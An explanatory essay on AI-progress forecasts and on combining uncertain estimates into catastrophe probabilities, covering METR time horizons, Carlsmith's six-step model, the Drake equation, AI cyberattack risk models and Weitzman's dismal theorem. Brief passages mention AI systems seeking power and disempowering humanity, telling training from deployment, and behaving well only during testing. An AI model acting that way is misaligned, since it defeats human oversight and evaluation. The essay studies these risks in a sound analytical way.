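METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a multiplier that high by November below 4%.

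They responded by discarding every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the futures that remain, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers dispensable, is February 2027. The date is later if the futures must also have a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering is a sound use of Bayes' rule if the original distribution was roughly right. But the surviving runs all come from its tail, where the forecasters had the least reason to trust the shape they chose. Tails with different shapes could have the same 4% probability but contain quite different futures. Lifland and colleagues also use the simpler methods and list possible faults in the model. They all now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

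### Forecasts and outcomes

Most forecasts of AI progress in recent years have underestimated its speed. The largest set of early forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests), described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table also includes a 2024 survey of AI researchers that Todd cites, and results from a panel that the institute surveys regularly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* gives the programming result.

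| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on a programming benchmark in 2026 | Expert median 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | Superforecasters $4.50 per kg, experts $3.50 | $7.50 |
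| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | Superforecasters 0.32 million tonnes, experts 0.60 | 0.01 million tonnes |

The last two rows come from the same tournament and show the opposite error. Forecasters expected at least 32 times as much carbon capture as there was.

Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes on four AI questions in the tournament. All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake instead of four. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about one in 32,000, but the forecasts would seem absurd on that basis only if the questions were independent.

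Some forecasts that looked too slow have since looked more accurate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40 hours. By March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, the longest horizon that METR reported for a public model was 27 hours, close to Cotra's median, although METR had added harder tasks by then.

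### A wrong tail or a changed trend?

A forecast of AI capability can miss because the assumed distribution had too thin a tail or because the rate of progress changed. If only the tail was wrong, the results after a surprise should usually be close to the forecast, whereas a change in the rate of progress keeps producing errors in the same direction.

A forecaster who keeps the two trends separate can learn fairly quickly which one holds. In the opening example, suppose the measured horizon follows the 3.6-month trend exactly, with a measurement error of half a doubling. The probability of the fast trend then rises from 20% to 48% after six months and 98% after a year. A forecaster who kept only a Gaussian for the growth rate would also update, but after a year would still expect a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

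Real measurements can be much noisier. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour model. The interval is wide because METR's tests then contained few tasks that long. It corresponds to an error of about 0.9 doublings. With that error, a year of data would raise the probability of the fast trend only to 53%.

For time horizons, the evidence now favours a changed trend. *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the figure METR reported again in November. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, which could still prove right.

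The choice of scale somewhat affects these rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the recent speed of growth, since the best models' horizons had passed 30 minutes by March 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope.

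Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, has also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results on its own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Over the next two years, it would fall by 0.31 at the new rate but by only 0.04 at the old one.

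Less than a year of data can't easily distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it was a jump, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Two broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

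The acceleration at Anthropic is open to a similar objection. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company may therefore have had one speed-up from the same technique, which would give less reason to expect another. METR's estimate of the speed-up is also uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

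### The slow tail

Forecasts of AI also have a long tail of late dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

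Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI capability arrives this century and, if it does, a median date of 2050 and a 75% chance of arrival by 2065. A Gaussian fitted to those two dates puts only about 1% of its probability after 2100, so it leaves out most of the 20% chance that the capability arrives later or never. A mixture can include that chance by using one component for dates this century and another for later or never. Including it moves the overall median from 2050 to about 2057.

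The same panel expected progress on time horizons to slow sharply. The median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, which implies a doubling time of two to three years. In May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours, already close to the prediction for the end of 2026.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, at first overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this figure to 75%. This may be partly because the scenario described the most likely path, which Todd notes came earlier than its creators' median. A long tail of slow outcomes puts the most likely date before the median. For example, if the wait for a milestone is lognormal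 with a median of 5 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in its logarithm, the most likely wait is 2.6 years and the average is 6.9.

Progress could still be slow for several reasons. METR's note on its simpler model mentions slower growth in computing power and staff around 2030, with no new way to turn spending into better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the acceleration at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already be slowing progress, but still finds it plausible that this limit will apply later. A model fitted to the recent acceleration contains no information about when that might happen.

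### How wide should the interval be?

People's intervals are often far too narrow, whatever distribution they assume. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected senior finance executives' 80% intervals for stock market returns, which contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If the errors were Gaussian, the true standard deviation was about 2.7 times what the executives implied, and a fall they would have given a 1% chance had about a 20% chance. Replacing a Gaussian with a Student-t of the same variance changes a 1% tail probability much less.

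Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the same overconfidence in more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty countries. Group forecasts often do better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The study found that probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median didn't clearly beat extending the current trend.

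AI experts have sometimes given intervals wide enough to contain the actual outcomes. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2016 survey asked 352 experts for 90% intervals on when AI would reach various milestones, and by 2023 they had been wrong only about the game Angry Birds, where they gave too early a date for AI to beat people. The article finds a later survey less reassuring.

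Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 information technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%, so the other five sixths must have come in slightly under budget on average. A manager who added 27% to every budget would have too much money for most projects and far too little for the ones that could ruin the company. Flyvbjerg and colleagues later fitted a power law to such overruns.

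### Can anyone forecast a heavy-tailed quantity?

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, reject single-number forecasts for quantities that grow multiplicatively, such as pandemic deaths. In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo gives thresholds for the tail exponent α. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and cannot be forecast. If α is between 1 and 2, the sample average converges so slowly that reliable forecasts may need more data than will ever exist. Cirillo also cites Taleb's rule of thumb that anything with α up to 2.5 is practically unpredictable.

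Taleb and other co-authors later extended the criticism to forecasting tournaments, where people mostly give probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that a new epidemic has a 10% chance of killing more than a million people. If deaths above that level follow a power law, the average toll of epidemics that exceed it is 2 million when α = 2 and 11 million when α = 1.1. The forecast is equally accurate either way, but the expected harm differs by a factor of more than five.

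Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that superforecasting research never set out to estimate survival functions for extreme events. They see no conflict between improving people's probability estimates and warning about systemic risk. Both sides have a point, because the probability of a yes-or-no outcome is enough when a decision depends on one threshold, such as whether a hospital will run out of beds. Forecasters can also give probabilities for several thresholds. In the epidemic example, the chance of more than 10 million deaths is 0.1% with α = 2 and 0.8% with α = 1.1. Checking which figure is right would take results from roughly a thousand comparable questions.

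This criticism applies less to forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone than to forecasts of how capable it will be. In the opening example, median growth is 11-fold and average growth is 29-fold, so a single number summarizes the capability forecast poorly. But with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold error in the task length that a milestone requires moves the forecast date by only a year.

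No comparable record exists for the harm that might follow. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so a good short-term record is not yet a reason to prefer a forecaster's number when multiplying probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

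## How should uncertain estimates be combined into a probability of catastrophe?

Forecasters should calculate the probability of catastrophe separately under each view of the world they take seriously, and only then average the results. If they average each part of the calculation first, the final probability can be several times too high or too low. They also have to allow for mistakes in the calculation, which matter most when the calculated probability is tiny.

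### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. Now suppose one unknown, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, is equally likely to give every step a 10% chance or every step a 90% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all six is (0.1^6 + 0.9^6)/2, or 26.6%.

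Multiplying is still valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. In this example, it is a mistake to use 50% for all six steps, because if the first step happens, that is evidence that the others are likely too. The second step then has an 82% chance, the third 89% and each of the last three about 90%. Multiplying these by 50% for the first step gives 26.6%.

When any one event would be enough to cause a catastrophe, a shared cause instead lowers the overall probability. With six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 50% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 98%. With the shared unknown, it falls to 73%.

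Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies the probabilities of six steps to estimate the risk that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The table gives these probabilities, each conditional on the steps above it. The last two columns show an invented example in which control is equally likely to be easy or hard.

| Step | Carlsmith | Control is easy | Control is hard |
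|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can build AI that plans and outperforms people at powerful tasks | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| They disempower all of humanity | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
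| All six | 5% | 0.2% | 22% |

The probability of catastrophe averages 11% across the two invented worlds, about twice Carlsmith's total, even though their probabilities for each step average to Carlsmith's. A forecaster who believed in these two worlds should have given 84% for the fourth step and 66% for the fifth, because the earlier steps coming true would be evidence for the hard world. Carlsmith's method is sound because its conditional probabilities allow for this, but few people can make such adjustments reliably by intuition.

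Carlsmith describes his numbers as subjective probabilities for imprecise claims, and he later raised his overall probability to more than 10%. The first number now looks low, and replacing it with 100% would raise the original overall probability to about 8%.

The number of steps is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a closely related argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Adding five steps at 80% each would cut any total by about two thirds. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected in a published review of Carlsmith's report that a long chain of conditions biases the answer downwards. A possible reply is that a chain exposes requirements that a vivid story leaves out. Neither argument establishes which total is right, but comparing a long version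 with a short one would show how much the number of steps affects the estimate.

### Experts who disagree

Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall probabilities of catastrophe from far below 1% to more than 50%. Combining such estimates is difficult, especially if the risk recurs. Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 20% each time a company releases a new kind of system, and there will be ten releases.

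| Method | Chance per release | Chance of catastrophe in ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the disagreement | 0.1% or 20% | 45% |
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 65% |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | 13% |

The first method averages the two experts' ten-release risks, 1% and 89%. The arithmetic mean of their per-release estimates is right for a single release, but over ten it would be right only if a new coin toss before each release decided which expert was correct. The geometric mean is too low even for one release, since it gives the more worried expert much less than half the influence.

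Keeping the experts' estimates separate also lets the forecaster learn from each release, as with the two trends in AI progress. After ten safe releases, the probability that the less worried expert is right rises from 50% to 90%, and the risk of the next release falls from 10% to 2%.

### The Drake equation

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a clear example of what point estimates can hide. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and how long a civilisation remains detectable.

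Sandberg and colleagues' simplest example has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints of 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10^−44. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

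The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. If the factors are independent, uncertainty about them doesn't change the mean of their product. But it often makes the product very small for every star at once, and then there may be no civilisations even among 100 billion stars.

Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor in the Drake equation at random from published estimates. The median number of civilisations in the galaxy was 100, but there was a 30% chance of fewer than one. When they instead used their own judgement of the uncertainty in each factor, the mean was 27 million and the median 0.32, with a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

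The second result depends mainly on the assumption that the rate at which life arises has a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Fixing all the other factors at their most optimistic published values still leaves a 41% chance that we are alone. Someone who rejects such a wide distribution can use the 30% figure instead, but that figure comes from a collection of published guesses, which isn't a measurement of uncertainty either. The main analysis also treats the factors as independent, though Sandberg and colleagues checked two ways in which they might be correlated and found modest effects.

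The same treatment would not reduce Carlsmith's 5%, because humanity goes through that chain once instead of 100 billion times, and the probability for a single attempt is the mean. Independent uncertainty about the six numbers would typically lower the median below 5% but leave the probability of catastrophe at 5%.

### Simulating AI-assisted cyberattacks

Some recent models of AI risk replace point estimates with distributions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without help from AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability of success, and the damage per successful attack. An attack succeeds only if every required stage succeeds, such as gaining access and then running malicious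 code.

These estimates rely on expert judgement because there is little direct evidence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that many AI risks have no precedent, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates for power plants. For one of nine kinds of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates and confidence intervals, discussed their differences and estimated again. Their estimates depended on how well an AI system performs on tests of hacking skill.

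Murray and colleagues fitted distributions to each expert's answers, ran a separate Monte Carlo simulation for each expert, and combined the results in a mixture. This keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% success rate and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% success rate. They predict 1 and 50 successful attacks, an average of 25.5. Averaging the inputs first would give 55 attacks with a 30% success rate, or 16.5 successful attacks.

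The distribution fitted to each answer matters too, particularly for quantities without an upper limit. Suppose an expert gives a median of $1 million for the damage from an attack and a 90% interval from $100,000 to $10 million. The table shows three distributions that match all three numbers.

| Distribution of the logarithm of the damage | Chance of more than $100 million | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
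| Uniform | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Gaussian | 1 in 2,000 | $2.7 million |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 110 | Infinite |

The first two give almost the same average, so a model of expected damage could use either. The third has no finite average, so an average calculated from simulated draws would depend on the few largest. Limiting the possible damage, for example to the value of the target company, would remove the problem.

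In the human study, estimates of quantities varied much more than estimates of probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The models' probabilities were similar to the human ones, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, and the total risk calculated from their estimates was lower. Their estimates were also less uncertain than the humans', especially for highly capable AI. The source of the estimates therefore affects both the total risk and its apparent precision.

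In seven of the nine models, AI systems available at the time increased the estimated damage. The models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. They also use hacking tests to predict success at tasks those tests don't cover, such as deceiving employees. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

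### When the argument itself is wrong

A simulation can't include the possibility that its own structure is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add this possibility with a simple formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A reported risk of one in a billion is only an estimate of P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the reported figure.

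A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues suggest assessing the theory, the model and the calculations separately, because each can fail in its own way.

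The Large Hadron Collider is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 when discussing the danger that the collider would create a destructive black hole. When an estimate is that low, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physics or the reasoning behind it is wrong.

One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree this is possible in general, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. An estimate like Carlsmith's 5% could move either way. With a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, the total risk is 6.5% if the risk given a flaw is 20%, and 4.6% if it is 1%.

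The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), which is usually even harder to estimate than the original risk. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If they share an assumption, the second may barely reduce the chance of error.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

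A probability of catastrophe is only half of a decision, since the size of the loss matters as well. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty about the tail can make the expected loss infinite:

1. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. An extra unit of it is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption has fallen to a tenth.
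2. Let Y be the logarithm of C, so the extra unit is worth e^(−ηY). If Y is Gaussian with a known mean and variance, the average of this value is finite.
3. In reality, people have to learn the variance from limited data, which turns the Gaussian into a Student-t.
4. For very negative Y, the probability now falls only as a power of Y, while the value of the extra unit grows exponentially. The average is therefore infinite.

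Taken literally, the theorem means that society should give up almost everything today to protect future consumption. More data doesn't remove the problem, because any finite amount of data leaves a power-law tail.

Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally, and removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. This minimum depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of that outcome, expressed as λ, a multiple of current consumption. For one person's death, λ is about 100. For the end of civilisation it is presumably larger, but nobody can measure by how much. The answer is now finite, but it depends on λ. With η = 2 and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the formula implies that society should give up 33% of its consumption to remove the risk if λ is 100, 83% if it is 1,000 and 98% if it is 10,000.

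### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus accepts the mathematics but doubts that its conditions hold. He points out that, under the same utility function, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. People accept tiny risks of death when avoiding them would be ruinously expensive, so the value of avoiding zero consumption should be very large but finite.

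A heavy tail isn't enough to make the expected loss infinite if it applies to consumption itself instead of its logarithm. Suppose the survival function of 1/C falls as x^(−k). The average of C^(−η) is then finite whenever η is less than k. (Nordhaus puts the limit at k + 1, which is correct only if k describes the density of C.)

To estimate k, Nordhaus studied falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, k was 4.2, well above the usual value of 2 for η. For falls of more than 70%, it was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so the most relevant data don't exclude an infinite average. The data also describe single countries, which, unlike the whole world, can receive outside help.

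Nordhaus also criticises how Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Weitzman averaged the studies' 95th percentiles and got 7°C. Nordhaus compares this with estimating a mean from one sample of 10 observations and another of 10,000. Averaging the two samples' upper limits gives 0.36, while pooling the data gives an upper limit of 0.02. Simple averaging ignores that independent evidence should narrow the uncertainty. But studies that share data or climate models aren't independent, and treating them as independent would make the tail too thin.

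Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C of warming per doubling of atmospheric CO2. Weitzman had anticipated this reply and argued that even if temperature has a limit, the damage at such temperatures is so uncertain that the loss is still effectively unlimited.

Later evidence is mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem with three climate-economy models. The results from two didn't support it, and those from the third did only when the distant future had enough weight. They also analyzed published estimates and couldn't reject the theorem.

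### What a limit on the loss changes

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) shows that when the loss is limited, a light tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. He compares an exponential and a Pareto-type distribution for warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. Consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its original level after T degrees of warming, and η is 2. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises with warming until it reaches a limit, then stays constant. The table gives the average of this value, which is 1 with no warming.

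| Warming at which the value stops rising | Exponential | Pareto-type |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

With a limit at 6°C, the exponential distribution gives the higher value because it puts more probability on moderately severe warming, between about 2 and 4.5°C. The heavy tail matters more when the limit is higher. Pindyck concludes that the whole distribution matters, and that a small but significant chance of catastrophe can justify strong action whether the tail is heavy or light.

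### Should safety evidence bound the worst case?

Some AI researchers want safety claims to rest on worst cases instead of averages. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that good average performance can hide rare, irreversible failures, and that an AI system might behave well only during testing. Aviation regulators aim for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour, but Navaie concedes that no specific threshold makes sense for AI yet, because there are no failure statistics and the systems keep changing. No finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might do. Navaie therefore asks researchers to provide evidence in proportion to the severity of the possible harm, which sets a standard for their work more than it bounds the risk.

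A strict worst-case rule would forbid almost everything, because almost any action carries some possibility of an enormous loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. It also notes that doing nothing is a choice too, so decision-makers can't avoid using rough probabilities.

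Pindyck points out that if society would pay 10% of its income to prevent each of 12 catastrophes considered alone, the total would be 120%. Society therefore has to compare the risks, which it couldn't do if the loss from each were infinite.

A finite loss makes it possible to compare risks of different probabilities. With λ = 100 and η = 2, Weitzman's formula implies that society should give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 5% risk, 9% to remove a risk of one in 1,000, and about one ten-millionth to remove a risk of one in a billion. These figures are too sensitive to λ to use as budgets. But at the probabilities that Carlsmith and others give for AI, even a much smaller λ would justify substantial spending. With λ = 10, society should still give up a third of its consumption to remove a 5% risk.
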